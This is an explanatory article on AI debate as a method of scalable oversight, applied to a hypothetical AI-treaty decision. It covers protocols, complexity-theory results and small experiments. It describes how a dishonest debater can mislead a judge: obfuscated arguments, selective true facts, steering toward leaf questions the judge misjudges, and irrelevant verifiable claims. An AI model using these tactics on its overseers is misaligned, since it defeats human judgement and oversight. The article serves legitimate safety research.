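# AI debate on strategic questions that lack ground truth

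## How an AI debate works and what a strategic question lacks

AI debate is a method for getting reliable answers from AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who depend on them. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a judge who could not work out the answer alone could still tell when one debater had exposed a false claim by the other, and that honesty would therefore be the best way to win.

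Researchers treat AI debate as part of scalable oversight, the problem of how people can keep giving accurate feedback to AI systems once their work is too difficult for people to check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) names debate as one of the main approaches, and its motivating example is an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The paper notes that many of the tasks people care about have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, so a human has to do some of the judging.

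A strategic question, such as those governments face, asks what other states or actors will do, or which policy is best, and someone must act on it before anyone knows the answer. It lacks ground truth, meaning a correct answer, obtained independently of the debate, against which to check the verdict. Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions that have ground truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that in such experiments the truthful debater is the one defending the position labelled correct. Nobody can label a position correct in this way when the question is whether to sign a treaty.

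### The debate game

Irving and colleagues set out the simplest version in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

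The judge also needs instructions, and the paper suggests "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." If the first debater wins with probability *p*, the second wins with probability 1 − *p*, so the two gain nothing by agreeing not to challenge each other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both behave honestly, but nobody has a definition of honesty to reward in advance, and debaters rewarded for looking honest could coordinate on consistent lies.

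"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for a trip to Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge could feel sure after any of these statements and be wrong. The debate therefore continues until one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

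Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through. If she does, she should lose, because Bali was already enough to beat Alaska. The debaters also don't list all the merits of the three places. The full case for the right answer is a tree of points and counterpoints too large to show to a person, and a debate follows a single path through it. The paper compares this to the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but one game between strong players is evidence about which opening was better.

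A debater in an AI debate can win by defeating just one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered. This rule suits a proof better than a case built from many weak pieces of evidence, which can survive the loss of one. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters in such cases state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that experiments would have to show whether debates of this kind work.

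The argument that honesty should win a debate relies on the Nash equilibrium, a state of a game in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, since an opponent can exploit any habit. Irving and colleagues start from the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They hope that, if this is true, every Nash equilibrium is an honest equilibrium, in which both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because a debater who does otherwise gives the opponent a winning reply. An analogy with complexity theory, in which a judge with little computing power settles problems far harder than it could solve alone, offers some support for this hope, but they treat the starting claim as an empirical matter that may hold in one setting and fail in another.

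A debater may also say that it does not know. The judge should reward this only if the debater successfully argues that its ignorance is justified. Otherwise a debater could win every time by pleading ignorance, and the debate would be useless. People would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance constantly, but they might well miss the opposite fault, where a debater should have admitted ignorance and its opponent could not win by pointing this out. The second fault is more worrying on strategic questions because "nobody can tell" is often the right answer to them.

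### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Researchers usually test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) had their expert argue for the correct answer half the time, so that the judge could not simply trust the expert.

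*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) drops the judge's questions and adds two variants of consultancy. Ensembled consultancy averages the results of two separate consultancies, one for each possible answer. Double consultancy puts both sets of speeches in front of one judge, but the consultants never see each other's claims. It therefore differs from debate only in lacking rebuttal, and comparing their results shows how much rebuttal adds.

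All three have rough equivalents in government. A consultancy resembles a briefing from a single official who argues for one position. A double consultancy resembles two ministries sending position papers without seeing each other's, and in a debate the ministries have to answer each other. A government could use any of the three on a pending decision, but judging whether the debate improved the judge's answer requires someone to know which answer was right.

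### Debate in training and debate at the moment of decision

"Using debate" can mean two different things. In the original proposal, debate is a training method. The verdicts serve as a reward signal, and over many debates the system should learn to give answers that would withstand criticism. Irving and colleagues write that after training it is enough to stop after step 2, so the system states its answer without a debate.

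The other use is to show a debate to the person who has to decide. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman describes a human judge who is responsible for answering a two-choice question, with help from the debating systems. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a plan that falls between the two uses, in which debates over the system's answers and retraining of the system continue while it is in use.

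A judge's error while advising spoils one decision, but a judge who errs in the same direction throughout training teaches the system a habit that it carries into answers nobody will debate. However, a leader who stages a debate between two systems that were never trained for it cannot rely on the equilibrium argument, because nothing has pushed those systems towards their best strategies.

### A treaty with five kinds of question inside it

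In a hypothetical case, state A must decide this week whether to sign an agreement with state B. The agreement would cap large AI training runs in both countries for two years, and inspectors could visit only the sites that each side declares. One AI debater argues that A should sign, and the other argues that it should refuse. A's head of government or a panel of officials judges the debate.

A debate on "Should A sign?" will soon become a debate about several questions, which differ in what could settle them.

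| Kind of sub-question | Example from the treaty | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable now | Does power use at B's declared sites fit a training run above the cap? | Meter readings, an inspection |
| True now but hidden | Does B have undeclared sites? Does its leadership intend to keep the cap? | Evidence that B keeps from A |
| Settled later | Will B comply for two years? | Events, if A signs and any breach comes to light |
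| Never settled | What would B have done if A had refused? | Nothing |
| Value | How much delay should A accept for a lower risk of a serious accident? | No observation |

Debate is best suited to the first row. The debaters can argue over cooling loads and chip counts until they reach a number that the judge can look up. The evidence may be far too long for the judge to read, but under the 2018 paper's proposal, debaters can reveal small parts of a very large source, such as one region of an enormous image. They can do the same with a long answer, so a debater could warn against one clause of a hundred-page recommendation without the judge reading most of it.

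Debate works only if debaters cannot fake what they reveal. Irving and colleagues give the extreme case of a coin toss whose result is never revealed, about which no useful debate is possible. The same is true of an undeclared site that has left no trace in any evidence available to A. If there are satellite images that the judge can open, the debaters can point to evidence in them. Without such images, a more capable debater will argue better about B's secret sites but be no closer to knowing whether they exist. B's intentions are even harder to debate, because B's leaders may not have decided what to do, so there may not yet be an intention to discover.

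The third-row question, "Will B comply?", resolves only if A signs. If A refuses, there will be no treaty to comply with, and the question joins the fourth row as a counterfactual about an option that nobody took. Any decision compares at least two futures, and A will see only one of them. A may also misread the one it sees. With inspectors confined to declared sites, A would see two years of clean reports whether B complied or trained a very large model at an undeclared site.

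### Truth that is expensive and truth that is absent

An exchange about philosophy offers a useful way to sort these rows. When the UK institute (UK AISI) posted its debate proposal online, the writer Wei Dai objected in the comments that debates would push human judges into unfamiliar territory, where they would need philosophical reasoning that is slow and error-prone. Martín Soto, an AI safety researcher, replied that the objection conflated two kinds of cases. In some, "there is a ground truth but it's expensive to compute". In others, there is no truth to find, and people have to deliberate and weigh their intuitions until they discover what they want.

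Soto expected the expensive kind to cause trouble in technical subjects before it did in philosophy, where he placed ethics and decision theory. He hoped for remedies that would work in any subject. He granted that choosing badly in ethics or decision theory could waste most of the future's potential, but he thought this was a separate problem from getting debate to work in the technical sense.

The top and bottom rows of the treaty table are easy to classify. Power use at a declared site has a true value that is easy to check. The trade between delay and danger has no true answer on Soto's account, though philosophers who believe in objective moral facts would disagree. The judge's role also depends on the type of question. The judge is less capable than the debaters on a factual question, but may be the final authority on a question of value if the judge is the person whose values count,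 as the traveller is when deciding whether beaches matter more than glaciers. A panel of analysts judging on behalf of A's citizens does not clearly meet that condition.

The rows in between fit less well. B either has an undeclared site or doesn't, so the question has a true answer, but "expensive to compute" misdescribes why it is hard to find. More computation won't help a debater if the available evidence doesn't indicate which answer is true. Debate can save a judge a great deal of thinking, but it supplies no new observations.

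Nobody can know this week whether B will comply, but some probabilities fit the available evidence better than others, and finding a good one takes the kind of work that Soto had in mind. Chance makes this harder. Irving and colleagues noticed that when every step of a process involves some luck, a dishonest debater can choose steps that are each plausible but together lead to an extremely improbable outcome. For example, a story in which B goes from one postponed inspection to a quiet exemption to an open breach could pass a judge's check of each step, even if the whole sequence is very unlikely. Irving and colleagues left open what form of debate would prevent this.

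What B would have done after a refusal is close to the line between questions whose answers are hard to find and questions that have no answer. If B's interests strongly favored one response, a historian with access to its archives might reach a well-founded view, and the truth would only be hard to find. But it is doubtful that there is any fact of the matter if the response would have depended on an argument in a cabinet meeting that never took place.

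These distinctions also affect what "honest" can mean. The UK AISI proposal can define honesty as giving correct answers because it covers only questions about AI research and excludes those that involve value judgements. A judge cannot apply that definition to the last two rows of the table, and cannot apply it to the third row this week. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* uses subjective questions whose answers neither judge nor debaters can look up, so it considers what the debaters believed beforehand. By a standard of that kind, a debater who sincerely gives B a 70 percent chance of complying is honest even if B cheats within a month, and two honest debaters can still disagree about whether A should sign.

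## What the honest-equilibrium argument assumes about the judge

Irving and colleagues base their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, on how arguments are built. If a conclusion follows from several smaller claims and is false, at least one of those claims is also false. The opponent chooses which claim to dispute. An opponent who always picks a false one narrows the disagreement at each turn until it reaches a leaf question, which is small enough for the judge to answer directly.

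### How a dispute narrows to one leaf question

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting the prime numbers below a very large limit. In a smaller version of the example, Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Alice must split her count in two. She gives four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second half, which really contains two.
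2. Alice gives one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the second figure.
3. Alice gives one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob disputes the second figure again.
4. Alice now has to name the prime, and she chooses 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and Bob wins.

The judge has added a few small numbers and tested one number. With a limit of about a trillion, the debate would take forty halvings and still end with a single test. If Alice had said six, she could have given a correct figure at every split, and Bob would have had no winning reply.

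The same method shortens any long sequential argument. One debater states what the argument has established by its halfway point, and the other chooses which half to dispute. Repeating this on the disputed half reduces a thousand steps to one in ten rounds.

This works only if Bob knows which half is wrong. He might not know when Alice uses an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a false conclusion in which neither debater can find the faulty step. The judge also has to be right about the number 15.

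### The analogy with complexity theory

Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. Theorists treat this as a rough standard for what is practical, because a method whose steps double with each added symbol soon takes too long to run. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program, H, and work out which problems H can settle with different amounts of help.

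Without help, H can solve only problems in the class P. If one debater may show H a proposed solution, H can also settle problems in the class NP, such as finding a school timetable without clashes, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. If Bob may then reply, Alice wins only if she can make a statement that satisfies H whatever Bob says next. Each further turn extends this condition by one move. When the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate covers the class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time. Working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go is one example. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

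Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, and they do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem also shows only that for every problem in PSPACE there is some judge program with which the best play gives the correct answer. H can therefore be chosen to suit the problem, whereas a government that uses debate for strategic questions has to rely on the officials it has.

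An ideal judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater, Alice, writes out every intermediate result of a computation, the other, Bob, points to one that does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that one. The amount the judge reads grows with the logarithm of the size of the computation, and is around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open how the figure changes when the judge must consult human values. Because the judge reads so little, nothing else in the transcript will correct the verdict if the judge misreads the place Bob points to.

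### Putting a person in the judge's place

Debaters can inspect a program's code, but they can only ask a person questions. Theorists therefore model the judge as a human oracle, a source that answers leaf questions without revealing how it reached the answers.

This change undermines a well-known alternative to debate, the ordinary interactive proof, in which a single untrusted system can convince a weak checker of the answer to any PSPACE problem. The technique turns the question into equations and tests them at random numerical points, most of which don't correspond to anything one could ask a person. An official can say whether an order for chips looks suspicious, but she cannot evaluate her own judgement as a polynomial. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the main theorems about single provers become false once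 a computation can consult a black box such as human judgement. Efficient checking is possible again with two competing provers, which is a theoretical reason to have a second debater.

Their paper also drops the 2018 assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and the judge does much less. The result holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, so it makes precise the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

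The debate concerns a set of written instructions, M, some of which call for human judgement. The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. A reviewer following M searches the literature, leaves out studies with clear methodological flaws, and analyses the rest. The human oracle judges whether a flaw is "clear".

If people always gave the same answer to the same question, Alice could write out everything M requires, Bob could point to one mistaken step, and the judge could settle the dispute by asking at most one question. Because people's answers vary, the main protocol treats them as random. Alice claims that M would output yes with probability at least 2/3, and Bob disputes this.

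1. At each step, Alice reports the probability that the step comes out as yes, given the earlier steps it depends on.
2. Alice and Bob together draw a random number that neither can rig. This number and Alice's probability decide how the step comes out.
3. Bob may challenge the step, which ends the debate there.
4. After a challenge, the judge samples that one step, which means putting the same question to human raters many times. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her figure, and otherwise Bob wins.
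5. If Bob never makes a challenge, the result of the last step is the verdict.

In the caffeine example, Alice reports a probability of 3/4 that a rater will find a clear flaw in a study. Bob challenges her, and she wins if about three-quarters of the raters find one. The protocol reaches the right verdict with probability at least 3/5, and taking the majority verdict over repeated runs makes errors rarer.

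The proof requires M to be stable, meaning that it satisfies a Lipschitz condition with some constant *K*. If the raters were replaced with others whose chance of saying yes differed by at most one percentage point on every question, M's own chance of saying yes would change by less than *K* points. Without a limit on *K*, Alice could misreport every step by an amount too small for the judge to notice, and the errors could add up and reverse the verdict.

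Forecasts are prone to this. Suppose state B will comply with the treaty if and only if ten independent conditions all hold. If each has a probability of 95 percent, the chance of compliance is about 60 percent. Lowering each probability by 5 points, to 90 percent, lowers the chance of compliance by about 25 points, to 35 percent.

The number of samples the judge needs grows with the square of *K*, but not with the length of *M*. Even when *K* is 1, the published constants require more than eight million samples of the challenged step, enough to detect an error of one part in 600. The theorem is about how the number of samples grows, so a practical version might need far fewer. But the samples must be independent, and cabinet members who have spent the week discussing the treaty together cannot provide many independent samples.

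### What "true" means in these proofs

In the doubly-efficient model, the correct answer is whatever M would output with the human oracle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, describes the aim as giving an AI system the same training incentives it would get from unlimited human judgement. Debate is thus a substitute for a review in which the judge would have to answer a great many questions, and it requires the judge to answer very few.

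This definition does not use an answer key. A debate on the treaty can finish tonight and keep its guarantee, provided the panel can answer the leaf question correctly tonight. The oracle may include sources other than people, such as search results and sensor readings, so the panel could consult a power meter at one of B's sites. But any source has to be available when the panel consults it, which rules out next year's events.

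The guarantee therefore does not cover what happens later. If the panel would conclude after unlimited review that B will comply, then "B will comply" counts as the correct answer, even if B breaks the agreement in the spring. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the most important safety problems to be those in which an AI system proposes a plan and argues step by step that it will have the desired outcome. On such a problem, debate can show that careful reviewers would accept the argument. How useful this is depends on how often the arguments they accept turn out to be right.

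In the protocol, Alice reports the chance that a rater says yes, not the chance that the event happens. Suppose the leaf question is "Will B comply for two years?" and every rater thinks there is a 60 percent chance. If they must answer yes or no, they will all say yes, so Alice would lose a challenge if she reported 60 percent and win if she reported 100. The designers could avoid this by asking "Is the chance of compliance at least 60 percent?", but the judge would then have to tell a 55 percent chance from a 65 percent chance, which is harder than recognising a badly designed study.

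### The leaf questions of the treaty

Suppose Alice argues that state A should sign the treaty because A would notice any cheating in time. When Bob challenges this, Alice replies that a training run above the cap needs a large site, and that satellites would reveal one. Bob challenges the claim about satellites, and Alice cites eleven hidden sites that A's analysts have found this way in other countries. The panel can confirm that the analysts found all eleven, but Alice's argument depends on how many sites they missed, which the panel cannot find out.

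Other lines of argument end in other leaf questions:

| Leaf question | What the judge can do | Can the judge answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did power use at a declared site pass 200 megawatts in May? | Read the meter records | Yes, if B cannot tamper with the meters |
| Does this satellite image show a cooling plant? | Ask several image analysts | Yes, with some random error |
| What share of hidden sites do satellites miss? | Count the sites that analysts found | Only in part |
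| Do B's leaders intend to keep the cap? | Interpret speeches and intelligence | With an opinion that it may never be able to check |
| Is the chance of two years' compliance at least 60 percent? | Compare past agreements | With an estimate; one outcome will barely test it |
| Would B race ahead if A refused? | Reason from B's interests | With an opinion, which nothing will test if A signs |
| Is a year's delay worth a given cut in accident risk? | Weigh A's priorities | Yes, if the panel may speak for A |

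The proofs treat all of these questions alike, because an oracle always returns an answer. A debate produces a verdict whether it ends on a meter reading or on the intentions of B's leaders, and a reader cannot tell from the verdict alone which kind of question decided it. The debaters also influence where the debate ends. A debater who expects the panel to misjudge the leaders' intentions in a predictable direction has a reason to steer the debate towards that question.

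### When a few checks make the judge worse

A small experiment suggests that one obvious remedy, letting the judge check facts independently, can make things worse if the judge checks only a few. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds, covering their states, history and political systems. Claude also wrote 106 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question asked whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economic position relative to another's. This resembles a strategic question, except that the fictional world provides a ground truth.

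Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, argued for the two answers with the description in front of them. The judge was either the same model or the smaller Llama 3 8B, and it saw only the debate. It could put a limited number of factual questions to another copy of the 70B model, which had the description and could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The figures show how often the dishonest debater won:

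| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, apart from the one for 20 checks, which comes from 39.

The experimenter read the debates that the judges got right without checks and wrong with them. In about 60 percent of these cases for the 70B judge, the checking model rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. In one of them, the judge asked whether a state had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but no dispute, yet the checking model answered "no". In about 80 percent of the cases for the 8B judge, the dishonest debater made a true but irrelevant statement, and the judge confirmed it and gave the debater credit for being right.

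The result is limited evidence about human panels. The models were weak by current standards, and a better checking model should make the first fault rarer. The 70B judge was also right 98 percent of the time while knowing nothing about the worlds, so the wrong answers must have been fairly easy to spot from the speeches alone, and checks could raise its accuracy only slightly.

The second fault could easily occur in the treaty debate. Alice says that B's declared sites have passed every inspection, the inspectors confirm it, and the panel trusts her more, although this has no bearing on undeclared sites. The doubly-efficient protocol avoids this fault because M specifies in advance how each step affects the conclusion, and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. But governments seldom have an agreed M for deciding whether to sign a treaty.

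### Debating whether a question can be answered

Wei Dai worried that people accept mistaken philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. Geoffrey Irving, now at the UK AI Security Institute, replied that imperfect theories can still be useful, as Newtonian physics is. Dai expected a disaster if people built an AI system through debate and used Newtonian physics to settle every question about physics, especially if the system had adversaries.

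Irving's answer was to restrict the questions. Suppose people have a physical theory that works within certain limits, while the AI systems have discovered a better one that people cannot follow. People still know the speeds and distances at which they have tested their own theory. A debate could therefore show that a question lies outside the range where their theory should be trusted, which is easier than showing what the better theory implies. People would give up some of the systems' knowledge, but they would avoid relying on answers they cannot judge.

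Irving considered the restriction tolerable only if people can manage without the better theory. If success requires perfect answers, for instance because several AI systems are competing and the better theory gives a decisive advantage, people who lack it will lose. He thought there was a fair chance that success does not require perfect answers, though he did not claim to be confident.

In the treaty case, a debater could argue that the history of nuclear inspections does not settle whether inspectors can enforce a cap on AI training, because computer chips are easier to hide than reactors. The panel can judge that argument more easily than it can estimate B's compliance. Yet the proposal suits strategic questions less well than physics. Physicists can state the speeds or energies at which a theory holds, but no similar scale shows how far a lesson from one treaty applies to another, so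 the debaters may disagree about that as much as about the answer. Irving's condition is also harder to meet, because states do compete. A must sign or refuse this week even if the debate shows that nobody can predict B's behavior, and B may be acting on advice that A has chosen not to trust.

### How later theory treats the oracle

Most of the newer protocols help Bob find Alice's mistake but still send the final question to the human oracle. Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol, was designed to cope with obfuscated arguments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* strengthens that protocol's guarantee so that honesty is the best policy on each question, whatever the opponent does, as long as Alice can make her case without relying too heavily on any single sub-claim. It also proves that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it only puts questions to the judge. Going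 further would require some other access to human judgement, and the paper considers it implausible that anyone could read a person's judgement like computer code.

Other work allows for an oracle that makes mistakes. *How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), drops the second debater, partly because two AI systems may differ in ability and both may be untruthful. One of its methods works when the final output would stay the same if a small share of the oracle's answers were wrong. A recommendation on the treaty might meet this condition if it drew on a hundred separate assessments and would stay the same if any five of them changed. It would fail the condition if all hundred relied on the same assumption about B's leaders, because an error in that assumption would make most of the answers wrong.

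*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) questions whether debaters can know the judge well enough. Earlier proofs give the debaters access to the oracle, which in practice means they can predict the judge's answers. Lechner and colleagues instead make the debaters learn how the judge decides from a series of verdicts. In some cases, opposing debaters can never learn to give correct answers, while cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

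Lechner and colleagues also find that a few wrong verdicts can greatly increase the number of mistakes a learner makes when learning from debate. For any number *d* above 1, they construct a problem on which a learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of *d* times *k* mistakes when the judge gets *k* debates wrong. In ordinary machine learning from labelled examples, by contrast, a system's error rate can fall towards the share of labels that are wrong.

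Lechner and colleagues also suspect that AI systems will surpass people mainly by having learned facts about the world that people have not, whereas debate theory usually assumes that their advantage is computing power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models this knowledge as a second oracle that the debaters can consult, which can answer questions that the human oracle cannot. In principle, a debater could break each answer into steps that a person can judge, but there might be as many steps as there are documents in the system's training data. A system that expects B to cheat because of a faint pattern across thousands of diplomatic cables could be right and still have no leaf question that the panel can answer.

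## What optimal debaters converge on when the outcome is still uncertain

A forecast rarely depends on a single step that is either right or wrong. The cases for and against expecting state B to keep the treaty each consist of several true facts, none of them decisive. A debater with the weaker case doesn't need to lie, because it can choose which true facts to present to the judge. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) worked out what two ideal debaters would do in this situation and how far their answer would be from the right one.

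### A debate made only of true facts

Kovařík and Carey call their model feature debate. It treats the world as a long list of facts, all of which both debaters know.

1. The debaters see a question whose answer is a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that B will comply.
2. Each debater states an answer without seeing the other's.
3. They take turns revealing one fact at a time, until each has revealed *N* facts.
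4. The judge forms a belief from its prior view and the 2*N* facts it has heard.
5. The debater whose answer is closer to that belief wins, and the other loses by the same margin.

The debaters never lie in this model. The judge can check one fact per debate, so an opponent could expose any false statement. The judge starts with the correct probabilities and updates them correctly on each fact. Its one weakness is that it treats the facts as if they had turned up by chance rather than being picked by a debater.

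For forecasts, the model adds an outcome, X, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Even the debaters do not know X. The right answer is the probability that X is 1 given every fact on the list, so a debate can reach that answer before anyone knows X. The definition also covers counterfactual questions, since it does not require anyone ever to learn X.

It does require each fact to have a correct weight, and the judge to know that weight. For an agreement with few close precedents, the panel would have to estimate the weights, and nobody could check most of the estimates.

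### The treaty debate in numbers

Weights are easiest to add as log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and 80 percent has log-odds of about 1.4. The weight of a fact is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the fact is if B will comply than if B will cheat. The weights add up if the facts are independent, meaning that for someone who already knew whether B would comply, learning one would give no information about the others.

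Suppose the panel starts at 50 percent and seven independent facts bear on B's compliance:

| Fact | Points towards | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| B kept its last arms agreement | Compliance | 1.0 |
| B let inspectors in early for a trial visit | Compliance | 0.8 |
| B's largest laboratory has moved to smaller models | Compliance | 0.6 |
| B has cut its budget for new data centres | Compliance | 0.6 |
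| B placed a large, unregistered order for chips | Cheating | 1.2 |
| A senior general attacked the treaty in a speech | Cheating | 0.3 |
| B was late in naming a liaison officer | Cheating | 0.1 |

The facts for compliance add up to 3.0 and those against to 1.6. The difference is 1.4, so the right answer is 80 percent.

In a debate of *N* rounds, each debater reveals its *N* strongest facts. Kovařík and Carey prove that the only equilibrium is for both debaters to give the answer that these facts will produce:

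log-odds of the answer = log-odds of the prior + the *N* largest weights for − the *N* largest weights against

The debate's error comes from evidence the judge never hears. In log-odds, the right answer minus the debate's answer equals the weight of the unheard evidence for compliance minus the weight of the unheard evidence against it.

| Rounds | Heard for | Heard against | Log-odds | Answer | Error in log-odds |
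|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 45% | 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 57% | 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 69% | 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 80% | 0 |

The one-round debate ends on the wrong side of 50 percent because it compares only the best fact on each side. The chip order is most of the evidence for cheating, while the evidence for compliance is spread over four facts, none of which outweighs the order by itself. By the fourth round, the debater arguing for cheating has only irrelevant facts left to mention.

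An honest debater would lose the one-round debate. If Alice honestly answers 80 percent and Bob answers 45, the panel ends at 45, so Bob matches the panel exactly and Alice misses by 35 points. Knowing this, Alice would also answer 45. The panel would then see two expert systems agree on 45 percent, and might reasonably but wrongly take this as evidence that the number is correct.

Adding a round can make the answer less accurate. Suppose the facts for compliance have weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, and those against have weights of 1.0 and 1.0, so that the right answer is 50 percent. One round gives 50 percent, two give 38, and three give 50. The right answer is guaranteed only when there are at least as many rounds as relevant facts. Either debater can then reveal all the facts, so the debate gives the right answer whether or not they are independent.

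Kovařík and Carey also show how a judge could estimate the remaining error. Suppose the panel knows that there are seven facts and that the debaters present their strongest ones first. After one round, five facts are left and almost any answer is possible. After three rounds, only one is left, and it can weigh at most 0.6 for compliance or 0.1 against, so the right answer must lie between 67 and 80 percent. In a decision about a real treaty, however, the panel wouldn't know how many relevant facts there are.

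Unlike the original proposal, the model lets Alice reveal only single facts, so she cannot say "Bob has one strong point and I have four good ones" and leave Bob to dispute it. Kovařík and Carey think such broad claims, which commit a debater to something an opponent can attack, are critical to debate's success. If debaters could make them, a short debate might reach 80 percent, provided the panel could tell whether Alice had summed up the evidence fairly.

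The calculation assumes that the facts are independent, which they often aren't in real life. If B moved to smaller models because of the budget cut, the last two facts for compliance are largely the same evidence. Counting that evidence once gives a 69 percent probability of compliance, while a panel that counts it twice will arrive at 80 percent.

### Three kinds of question that short debates get wrong

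Kovařík and Carey construct three kinds of question on which feature debate does especially badly, even though every statement in it is true.

Some claims are conjunctions, which are true only if many separate things are true. Suppose B has ten laboratories able to exceed the cap, and Alice correctly claims that none of them is preparing to. The panel thinks each laboratory is as likely as not to be preparing a run. In five rounds Alice can clear five laboratories, but the panel still gives her claim only a 3 percent chance of being true, because all of the other five would also have to be not preparing a run. Bob can keep the panel's belief that low by talking about something else. If Alice's claim were false, Bob could refute it by naming a single laboratory. Claims that a country is fully compliant, or that a defence has no gaps, are also conjunctions.

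**Unstable verdicts.** On other questions, each new fact can reverse the answer. Suppose a source tells A that B has ordered a secret training run. The panel then learns that B had discovered the source and fed it a false story, and later that the officer who revealed this deception was himself working for B, to protect a real run. If the panel considers each twist unlikely until it hears of it, it will be confident after every statement and reverse its view after the next. If it considers each twist as likely as not, it will stay at 50 percent until it has heard the last one. Unless one debater has enough turns to reveal everything, the best strategy for both debaters is then to answer 50 percent, even though the facts they know settle the question.

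**Distracting evidence.** A true fact may look damning until someone explains it. Suppose Bob reveals that a military convoy entered a closed site at night. The convoy was carrying parts for a hospital generator, but Alice needs a turn to say so, or three turns if the explanation depends on three documents. Bob can then bring up another convoy, and repeat this until the debate ends or the panel loses patience and goes with its first impression. Unlike a debater facing an obfuscated argument, Alice knows exactly what is wrong with Bob's point, but she runs out of time to explain it.

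These are worst cases, built to show how badly a debate can fail. Kovařík and Carey note that it is still unclear how many real policy questions resemble them. They also describe a favourable case, in which the judge knows in advance that some facts can affect the answer only slightly. A debate can then come close to the right answer long before every fact has been revealed.

### Reversing the order of speakers

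A panel can look for some of these failures without knowing the right answer. In feature debate, speaking last is never a disadvantage, and it is a large advantage when the opponent would have had a good reply. The panel can therefore hold the debate twice, once with Alice speaking last and once with Bob speaking last. If it ends at 70 percent in one case and 40 percent in the other, at least one of those answers is off by at least 15 points, whatever the right answer is. This is one of the few checks that a government could apply to a question that will never resolve.

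A small difference between the results of the two speaking orders is much weaker evidence that the debate worked. Independent facts add up to the same total whoever speaks last, so the one-round treaty debate ends at 45 percent in both orders and passes the test despite an error of 35 percentage points. The debate about ten laboratories also passes, because the panel disbelieves Alice in either order. The test does detect the failure in the double-agent story, where the last speaker can move the panel from near certainty of one answer to near certainty of the opposite. It also detects the failure in the convoy example if Bob can save the convoy for the final statement and Alice has not explained it in advance.

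An experiment with an AI judge found the second-speaker advantage that the model predicts. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* had four language models debate 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, with a weaker model as judge. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favored the second speaker in five of the six pairings.

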